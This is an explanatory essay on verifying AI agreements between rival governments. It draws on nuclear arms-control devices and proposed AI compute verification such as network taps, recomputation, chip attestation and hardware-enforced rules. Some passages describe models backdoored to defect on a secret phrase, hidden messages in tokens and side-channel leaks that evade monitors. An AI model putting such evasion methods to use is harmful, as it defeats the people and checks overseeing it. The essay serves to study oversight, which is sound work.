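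The main argument comes from METR's experience. To prepare a report on the risk that AI companies might lose control of their systems, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed account of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

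A questionnaire like this finds only the problems its writers thought to ask about. With open research, outsiders would not need to know in advance what to look for. They could also check compliance with even a vaguely worded rule, because experts from competing companies would be watching and could object at once. Planned Obsolescence adds that open research would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies may come to depend on.

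The proposal addresses the theorem most directly by letting rivals read the training data and code. A company that wanted to train a model to defect on receiving a secret phrase would have to put the phrase where its rivals could read it, so inspectors would not need to find it among billions of weights. But nobody can fully predict a model's behavior from the way it was trained, so open research protects better against deliberate tricks than against accidents.

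Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that cooperation through shared code and mutual inspection would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to surrender much of its lead over China. The author expects that the world will probably settle for a more limited system of outside auditors, and hopes that auditors who work inside the companies can achieve a great deal. In a small trial of this approach, one METR employee spent three weeks on a test inside a company and told colleagues nothing about how it was going.

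Sharing research could make a later defection more rewarding, because a country that left the agreement would take all of its rival's research with it. However, that country would no longer be far behind or far ahead, and its sudden silence would warn the other side. It is harder to answer the objection that a country could run a secret laboratory that uses the shared research and publishes nothing, since open research alone would not reveal it. Open research can therefore secure restraint only if each side can also find out whether the other has large undeclared computing facilities.

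American politics was far from accepting any of this in the autumn of 2026. Claims Journal reported that two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, had proposed a narrow antitrust exemption so that AI companies could share information about certain dangers. Those dangers included attempts by Chinese companies to take American firms' data, whereas Plan A would open the research itself to China. President Trump, who opposed any effort to restrict AI, had called fears that it might threaten human existence "a hoax".

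## Monitoring devices that nuclear rivals could both trust

Nuclear-armed states have long looked for ways to check each other's promises without complete openness. Their engineers have built instruments that check one agreed fact about a missile, an explosion or a warhead and keep everything else secret. This work is the best practical evidence on whether rivals that expect each other to cheat can rely on the same equipment.

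### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states sign few agreements to limit weapons, despite the high cost of arming, because inspectors searching for banned weapons also see things that would help an enemy in a war. They call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but states refuse to give inspectors that access because of what else they would see.

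In their model, state B may arm in secret, and state A monitors B and rewards it for holding back. An attempt to arm succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out anyway, because B will want to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let *k* be the cost of the attempt, *G* what B gains by succeeding instead of facing punishment, and *S* the value that the deal creates, which is the most A can offer as a reward. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

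[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A more decisive weapon raises *G*, so A needs a better chance of detecting a failed attempt. If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1, that chance must be at least 44% when *G* is 60 and at least 89% when *G* is 100.

The trade-off also sets an upper limit on τ. As B opens up, A learns where B's forces are and how to defeat them, which makes attacking more attractive. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, so B will not open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only if the level of openness that reassures A is below the level that endangers B. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat,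 and would not require perfect monitoring.

Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

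Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies could count battleships without permission. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

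These cases draw on what officials wrote and said in private, so they are good evidence that the trade-off influenced decisions, but weaker evidence that it was decisive. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

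### Seismic stations on a rival's soil

When direct inspection would reveal too much, an instrument might reveal less, but each side then needs its own assurance about the instrument. The inspecting side needs *authentication*, which *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk 2015) defines as covering both equipment and data. Inspectors must know that the equipment reports accurately, that the data came from it at the right time, and that nobody altered the data afterwards. The host needs to know that the instrument reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. If the inspectors build the instrument, the host will suspect a hidden spying device, and if the host builds it, the inspectors will suspect a hidden switch that produces false readings.

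American engineers designed unattended seismic stations to stand inside the Soviet Union and detect secret underground nuclear tests. Soviet technicians might have replaced the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. Encrypting the data could have protected the record, but Soviet officials would then have been unable to check what the stations were sending to the United States.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes a solution that leaves the data readable. A circuit combines each second of data with a secret key to compute a short code, and the station transmits the code with the data. The host can read everything immediately but cannot compute the right code for altered data. The circuit sits deep in a borehole beside the seismometers and destroys its keys if anyone tries to raise it. According to Anderson's *Nuclear Command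 and Control* (2008), engineers planned to fit the sensors in a steel tube and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig them out would probably shake the ground enough for the seismometers to detect it.

With a secret key, the monitoring side can also compute valid codes, so it could fake a record of an explosion and accuse the host. The host could also dismiss a genuine record as fake. Digital signatures largely solve this problem, because the station signs its data with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a government could still disown an embarrassing record by claiming that a defector had leaked the private key. Anderson explains that the station therefore has to generate the key itself, after both sides have sealed the equipment, so that no person ever holds the key.

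In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, proposed linking two or more authentication systems, one from each party. Each party then has to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge a record undetected unless all the parties conspire. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but it protects only the data, because he assumed that the instrument itself was sound.

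Engineers proposed checking the instrument with a method called *cut and choose*. One side builds several identical devices, and the other picks some at random to take apart. Suppose the builder makes ten, and the other side dismantles five and puts one of the rest into service. If the builder has tampered with all ten, the other side will find out, provided it can recognise the tampering. If the builder has tampered with only one, there is a 50% chance that the other side will dismantle it and a 10% chance that it will go into service.

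The network built to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses some of these ideas. Because many countries share its data, the Sandia study *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public keys, which let every member check records without being able to forge them. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice* describes how the stations authenticate their data at source. About 80% of the stations were already in provisional operation when it was published, although the treaty has never entered into force.

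### A secret message inside an honest answer

A device can also reveal secrets through an answer that both sides have approved. In the late 1970s, the United States considered moving 100 Minuteman nuclear missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet first strike would then have had to destroy every silo to be sure of destroying the missiles. To comply with the planned arms limits, the United States also had to show that the silos held no more than 100 missiles. Anderson describes a proposal to put a Soviet sensor in each silo that would report, in one signed bit, whether the silo was full or empty. American technicians would shuffle the sensors before installing them so that the Soviets could not match the reports to silos.

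A sensor that could secretly send ten extra bits would have ruined the plan, because ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,024 places. Simmons found that a digital signature can carry those bits. Some signature schemes use a new random number for every message, so a sensor that had worked out its location could try different random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature matched the silo's number. This would take about 1,000 attempts. The signature would still be valid, and nobody else would notice anything wrong. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the study of such hidden messages to this episode. The remedy is a scheme in which the message and the key completely determine the signature, so the sensor has no choice it could use to hide information.

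The United States never adopted the plan, as relations with Moscow worsened after 1980. Still, the plan showed that a host has to examine the form of an answer as well as its content.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but was not ratified for 16 years. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all said the United States could not be certain from a distance whether a Soviet test was over the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

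The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which technicians bury an electrical cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the cable had to be within 10 or 15 yards of the blast. The Soviet Union preferred to measure tremors from many miles away. The American method therefore brought foreign technicians and recorders much closer to a country's nuclear devices.

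In 1988 the two governments settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, while the other's scientists measured it with their own equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and had no purpose other than the experiment. For the Soviet test, the US Air Force flew in 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment, and the Soviets let the Americans drill the hole for it with an American rig. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment's success with the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

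The visitors brought their own instruments, so they had less reason to doubt the readings than if the host had supplied the equipment. The host took on most of the risk by letting them in.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic measurements as a fatal flaw because they wanted to continue testing. If they are right, the experiment removed an excuse as well as a genuine worry, though a government that does not want an agreement can always ask for a better instrument.

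### An X-ray machine at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections of missile sites at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too many secrets. The treaty instead allowed each side to station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gate but could not enter the factory.

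The Soviet factory was at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage through the wall of the railcar. Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah had an easier task and at first used a tape measure and a measuring rod.

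An X-ray machine that can measure a missile might also reveal how it is built. A former American inspector recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials worried about this and about the rays' effect on the missile's fuel. They had the right to approve the machine's technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before anyone used it.

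On 1 March 1990 a missile left the factory before the two sides had agreed that CargoScan was ready. The inspectors watched the railcar in a building at the gate while the two governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets insisted on moving it out, but first opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it was not a two-stage SS-20. Two more missiles left without a scan that day, and the US secretary of state protested to Moscow. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory and agreed on new procedures, and CargoScan was in use by the end of the month.

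The treaty already allowed inspectors to open canisters as a fallback, which helped keep the dispute from becoming an accusation of cheating. They could choose eight missiles a year to examine this way. If 80 missiles left the factory in a year and ten were banned, eight random openings would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one banned missile. If only one were banned, the chance would be 10%. Such checks deter large-scale cheating much better than a single violation.

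The gate was a compromise between transparency and security, but reaching it took more than engineering. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet leaders came to believe their military was objecting to hide waste and incompetence, not to protect real military strength. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives political change a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals with a good device may therefore still have to wait for a government willing to use it.

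START, the later treaty on long-range missiles, continued the monitoring at Votkinsk but did not allow X-ray images. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, inspectors measured and looked at the canisters, and every SS-25 had its own identifying mark.

### From a detector to a red or green light

Warheads are harder to check than missiles because almost any useful measurement of a warhead is secret. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, and a full record of them can reveal what the warhead contains and something about its design. An *information barrier* is equipment that makes such a measurement but reveals only an agreed answer, usually yes or no.

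From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted the agency to confirm that material from dismantled weapons stayed out of their arsenals. But the agency employs people from many countries, and showing them weapon designs could have helped nuclear weapons spread.

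The three parties planned to check a few *attributes* of each closed container. A typical set has three:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium is of the kind used in weapons, with no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239.
- Its mass is above an agreed threshold.

The parties drafted a model agreement, but the United States and Russia never submitted any material under it. Russian scientists later built a device that checked all three attributes and demonstrated it to American specialists in 2009.

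The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help to verify disarmament. Their information barrier, in its version for plutonium, works roughly as follows:

1. The host places a closed container in front of a germanium detector.
2. Each gamma ray that the detector absorbs produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy.
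3. The electronics sort the pulses by energy into a spectrum, which stays inside the device.
4. A simple processor looks for the peaks that plutonium produces and compares the peak from plutonium-240 with the peak from plutonium-239.
5. If the peaks are present and the ratio is below the threshold, a green light comes on. Otherwise the light is red.

The choice of detector matters because two of the most useful peaks are close together, at roughly 642 and 646 kiloelectronvolts. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the width of a peak is typically 7% of its energy in a sodium iodide detector and 0.2% in a germanium one, or about 45 and 1.3 kiloelectronvolts at these energies. A germanium detector can therefore separate the two peaks, which sodium iodide would blur together, but it needs cooling.

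Specialists from the two countries designed the device together, using simple, inexpensive parts so that each side could understand all of it. They planned to make several identical copies and choose at random which one would measure the warhead and which ones the two sides would take apart. Examining the other copies is essential because the host cannot safely let inspectors take home a unit that has measured a real warhead.

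In 2009 the two countries rehearsed an inspection in Norway with an early version of the device. They swapped their real roles, so that Norway played a nuclear-armed state and the UK sent the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

An information barrier makes mistakes hard to explain. A red light might mean that the host has cheated, that the container was in the wrong place or that a cable was loose, and the inspectors can't look at the spectrum to find out. Testing the device on non-secret material before and after the inspection reduces this problem but does not remove it. The two governments would also need to agree in advance how to respond to a red light.

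### Comparing warheads without learning what is in them

A green light means only that a container holds a certain amount and kind of plutonium. A dishonest host could put a plain lump of plutonium in the container and keep the warhead. Inspectors could rule this out by comparing the object with a warhead they know is real, but a record of the real one would contain the secrets the host wants to protect.

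Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version uses neutrons. A beam passes through the object, and a set of detectors behind it counts the neutrons that arrive at each position. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If *N* is a total that both sides have agreed on and *T* is the count that a real warhead would produce at that position, the starting count averages *N* − *T*. After the test, the detector shows about

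(*N* − *T*) + *T* = *N*.

Every detector therefore shows about the same number, whatever the warhead looks like inside. If *N* is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 800 neutrons through to one detector, the host loads 4,200 and the inspectors see about 5,000. If a fake lets 1,100 through, they see about 5,300. Random variation would usually be about 70, so the fake stands out. The inspectors can't learn anything from the random variation either, because it depends only on *N* if the starting count and the neutron count both vary the way radioactive counts normally do.

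The host might try to cheat by loading the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a warhead they know to be real. They could take the real warhead from a deployed missile they choose. If the host has prepared one set for the fake and the other for the real warhead, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will swap them and see both tests fail. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 3%.

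The proposed detectors contain no electronics. Each holds tiny droplets of liquid in a gel, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. A hidden switch would be much harder to build into such a detector than into a computer.

Secrecy depends on the host being honest and careful. When a test fails, the pattern of wrong counts shows how the object differs from the real warhead. That is a fair penalty for cheating, but a host that accidentally placed a genuine warhead at the wrong angle would also reveal information.

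Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that it worked on real arrangements of small aluminium and steel cubes, which contained no nuclear material.

### Processors too old to be suspicious

Random selection and dismantling help only if the examiners can recognise a sabotaged part. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors. Because this adds no circuits and leaves the wiring unchanged, an examiner looking at the chip's layout would see nothing wrong.

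Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser responded to this kind of threat in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). They built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. Its designers could not have foreseen that it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to build in a hidden switch for that purpose. It also has only a few thousand transistors, so specialists can examine every one. It is slow, but fast enough to compare two gamma-ray spectra.

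Someone could still manufacture a doctored copy of an old chip, so the two sides would have to buy their processors in a way that neither could predict. The approach also works only for simple tasks. Monitoring AI chips would require much more powerful equipment, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists mutually vetted devices for this purpose among the things engineers have yet to develop.

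Inspectors could also test devices without fully understanding them. Researchers at Berkeley Lab have worked on feeding the same unusual inputs to gamma-ray detectors that should be identical and looking for differences in how they respond. This may reveal careless tampering, but it could easily miss a switch that responds only to one particular signal, just as ordinary questions can miss an AI model's secret phrase.

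### Objects and intentions

The devices that governments used under treaties in force were simpler than the ones that scientists only demonstrated.

| Device | What it checks | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| CORRTEX cables and seismometers | Size of an explosion | Tried in 1988, then part of verification under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in force from 1990 |
| CargoScan | Length and diameter of a missile's second stage | Used under the INF Treaty from 1990 |
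| Seismic stations that sign their data | Underground explosions | Operating provisionally, although the test-ban treaty is not in force |
| Minuteman silo sensors | Number of missiles | Proposed but never used |
| Trilateral Initiative devices | Kind and amount of plutonium | Demonstrated only |
| UK–Norway information barrier | Presence and kind of plutonium | Demonstrated only |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Whether two objects match | Laboratory test with metal cubes |
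| Barrier with a 6502 processor | Whether two gamma-ray spectra match | Prototype |

No pair of rivals has relied on an information barrier to check real warheads under a treaty. The demonstrations show that the physics works, but neither side had much to gain by defeating the device. Both sides had more at stake at Votkinsk, where a machine that only had to measure length still caused a diplomatic crisis.

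All these devices measure physical properties of existing objects, so they cannot detect a government's intentions, which can change without affecting any reading. They also check only the objects and places that both sides have agreed to include. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile banned by the INF Treaty, and Russia denied it. The INF inspections at Votkinsk had ended in 2001, and the American monitors who stayed on under START left when that treaty expired in 2009. Even if they had still been there, their equipment could not have detected a missile being made at another factory.

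Arms control can often work even when states don't know each other's intentions, because weapons take time to build. A state that sees a rival building a battleship has years to respond, whatever the rival plans to do with it. The owner of a computer can replace one program with another in seconds, so software gives rivals much less warning.

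## Proving which AI model a rival is running

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that the program a side shows is the one that later acts for it. But a government could show its rival a cooperative AI model and then switch to another. The rival needs continuing proof that the model it examined is the one running in buildings it cannot freely enter. Engineers are closer to providing that proof than to telling from a model's weights what it will do.

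A company can already identify its model to a rival without handing it over, by sharing a fingerprint of the model file. A *cryptographic hash function* makes this fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from a fingerprint or make a second file that matches it. Inspectors can also use the fingerprint to tie their test results to that exact file. But the fingerprint does not show which file the machines load after the inspectors leave.

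### Recording first and checking later

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a plan for checking what the machines run. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The plan is a working draft and assumes the worst of both sides: each government colludes with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. With the declared fingerprint added, it works roughly as follows:

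1. The host, which owns the machines, gives the inspectors the fingerprint of each model it intends to run.
2. Taps on the cables in and out of a group of machines copy all the traffic. They compute hashes of it and send only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself, with a list of the jobs that produced it and the settings of each job.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
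5. The host loads the matching traffic and the model's weights into a few sealed computers inside its own building. These check the traffic against the chosen hashes and the weights against the declared fingerprint.
6. The sealed computers run the job again and compare the result with the recorded output.
7. If everything matches, the inspectors learn only that. If something does not, they learn which hashes failed.

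Because the inspectors already hold the hashes when they choose which records to check, the host cannot invent records to pass the check. A secret instruction to defect would either pass through the taps and appear in the record, or bypass them and probably change the model's output, causing a mismatch.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the same light to both sides, and either side can examine the glass under a microscope. The host uses its copy to confirm that the taps are sending correct hashes and nothing else. At least three sealed computers repeat each job, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, and no result leaves unless their outputs match. This resembles Simmons's scheme for treaty data, in which each party trusted only the part it had supplied.

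Repeating the jobs requires powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to guarantee they haven't been sabotaged. Cankaya proposes that a much simpler device send the chip a job's inputs but not the output the host reported. A sabotaged chip then has no answer to copy, so it can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

The inspectors' computer could still be rigged to leak information through deliberate disagreements. Each such failure can reveal one bit, and ten bits would have been enough to give away a missile's silo in the Minuteman plan. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a maximum number of failures.

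A host that cannot produce the traffic behind a hash has failed the check. A mismatch in the repeated job is harder to interpret, because it could mean cheating, a wrong entry in the host's list or a fault in the equipment. If one in 100,000 checks on honest hosts failed, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms. A cheating host could pass off a violation as one of these, but a government that treated every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

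The taps cover only the cables they are on, so a tap between racks of machines misses any traffic that stays inside a rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. For models in ordinary use, the plan is to monitor traffic crossing a boundary around a few hundred chips. Training may require a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much busier cables inside.

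A host might also send results past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 500 years to smuggle out two terabytes of weights. But the same leak could carry 11 megabytes of text a day, or nearly two million words, enough for a hidden model that only gives advice.

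### How many outputs to check

Inspectors don't need to repeat every job. Suppose they check each output with a probability of 1%, and the host has secretly used an undeclared model for 300 outputs. Each of these escapes with a probability of 0.99. If the choices are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The same formula gives the number of checks needed when a fixed share of outputs is false. If 1% are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the host has produced a million outputs or a trillion.

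A single failed check is enough to expose a host that is trying to cheat secretly. But as with the missile canisters at Votkinsk, sampling is much better at catching large-scale cheating than a few violations. If inspectors check 1% of outputs, they have a 1% chance of catching a single violation and less than a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect a banned model used as a research assistant, which would involve millions of outputs, than one used to order a cyberattack, which might take a single output.

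The calculation also assumes that every check of a false output exposes it. This requires inspectors to distinguish false outputs from honest ones that came out slightly differently.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

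The order on a real chip depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

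Models normally choose tokens partly at random, but two computers that start from the same *seed* generate the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues use this to measure how far an output departs from what it should have been. Inspectors run the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than generating it again, and find the token that the copy would have chosen at each position with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. For the rest, the method scores how far the reported token fell short of the expected one. It then averages the scores over many tokens and flags the output if the average is higher than honest operators produce.

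The researchers tested this method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, or weights. It needed at most 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a version compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For the largest model, ordinary differences between two types of chip hid the smallest changes, but inspectors could detect those changes when they used the same equipment as the host.

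Operators can also run a model incorrectly by accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that kept its systems from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A treaty inspector who found such a fault might well mistake it for cheating.

Any tolerance for noise also leaves room to cheat. A host could retrain a model so slightly that its outputs stayed within the permitted range, and undetectable deviations of this kind rule out cooperation. It could also hide messages in the tokens that are allowed to vary. If two tokens in every hundred could each take either of two values, a 1,000-token answer could carry about 20 hidden bits.

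In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that inspectors can often do without this tolerance, because most of the noise isn't random. The calculation comes out the same to the last bit if the host records five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the chips divide the work;
- the versions of the software;
- the number of requests in the batch at each step.

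The exception was software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found only in some routines for compressed models. Inspectors do not need identical chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step. It exactly reproduced the calculations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on several types of NVIDIA chip. The program is slow, but inspectors check only a sample, so Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough.

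Exact matching can also expose hidden work, because if a host adds undeclared requests to a batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding of the declared outputs. But some batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when models were reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

The method is promising for a treaty because it replaces a statistical argument with a pass-or-fail result. But Cankaya tested it only on NVIDIA chips and for running models, not training them. The imitation program also doesn't yet cover the design that most leading models use, in which only part of the model processes each token. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where companies mix different chips and software.

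Zero-knowledge proofs, which the previous section described for warheads, could one day replace the sealed computers. The host would prove, without revealing the weights, that a declared model produced an output. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that such proofs could also cover training. They note that legal limits based on the computing power used in training currently rely on companies' own reports.

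### Signatures from the chip

Many modern chips can produce evidence about what they are running, a process engineers call *remote attestation*. As the machine starts, secure circuits compute hashes of the software and the model, then sign them with a private key stored in the chip. Anyone can check the signature, and inspectors can compare the hashes with the declared ones.

Attestation is much simpler than taps and sealed computers, and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting an employee who has tampered with a model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. But a signature is only as trustworthy as the chip and the people who handle its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 specialists, warned that today's chips offer limited protection against skilled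 physical attacks. Governments have the laboratories to attempt such attacks, and a government that extracted one private key could sign whatever it liked. The report also described current versions of the technology as generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale.

### Chips that enforce the rules

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would prevent violations as well as report them, whereas attestation and recomputation only report them. In this proposal, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second, secure processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Ammann (one of FlexHEG's designers) and Hastings-Woodhouse write in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that it could, for example, stop a chip from joining a training run above an agreed size or from continuing to train a model that has not passed the required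 tests.

The checks happen inside the enclosure, so the owner's data does not have to leave the building. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the chip disables itself. The rules are software, and an agreed number of authorised parties could change them by jointly signing an update. A treaty could therefore keep up with the technology, but each government would own chips whose permitted uses partly depended on its rivals.

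The United States and China would have to decide who makes the secure processor. If an American company makes it, China will suspect a hidden switch that could disable Chinese data centres or exempt American ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several answers:

- Both sides review an existing design. This is probably the quickest option, but reviewers can miss a subtle weakness, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two encryption standards.
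- Both sides create a new design together and justify every choice to each other.
- Each side supplies its own secure processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Each side could also supply its own enclosure, one inside the other.
- Each side makes the enclosures for the other side's chips, since it has every reason to make them hard to open. This would not work for the processors themselves, because their maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

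Using two processors seems the most convincing of these for governments that expect to be cheated, because neither has to find a flaw in the other's work. Aarne and Petrie suggest it might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But a side that could make its own processor disagree on command could shut down the other side's chips, so this design protects against false approval better than against sabotage.

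Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with ten, the chance would be 1%. Training a large model in secret would take many tampered-with devices, but they point out that one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

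### Combining devices with people

No single method is reliable enough yet, so researchers have considered how to combine them. The July 2025 report by Baker and colleagues splits the task into four parts: confirming that declared models and outputs are genuine, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The report proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which might eventually be sufficient on its own.

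| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip runs | Relies on suppliers that one side may distrust; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A comparison of the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
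| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what happened | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spying and hacking | Hard for anyone else to check |

The layers share some weaknesses. The taps and the sensors both need a trusted place to analyse the data, so a flaw there could defeat both. The last three layers all become weaker when only a few loyal people know about a violation, but they could be ready much sooner because they need no new technology.

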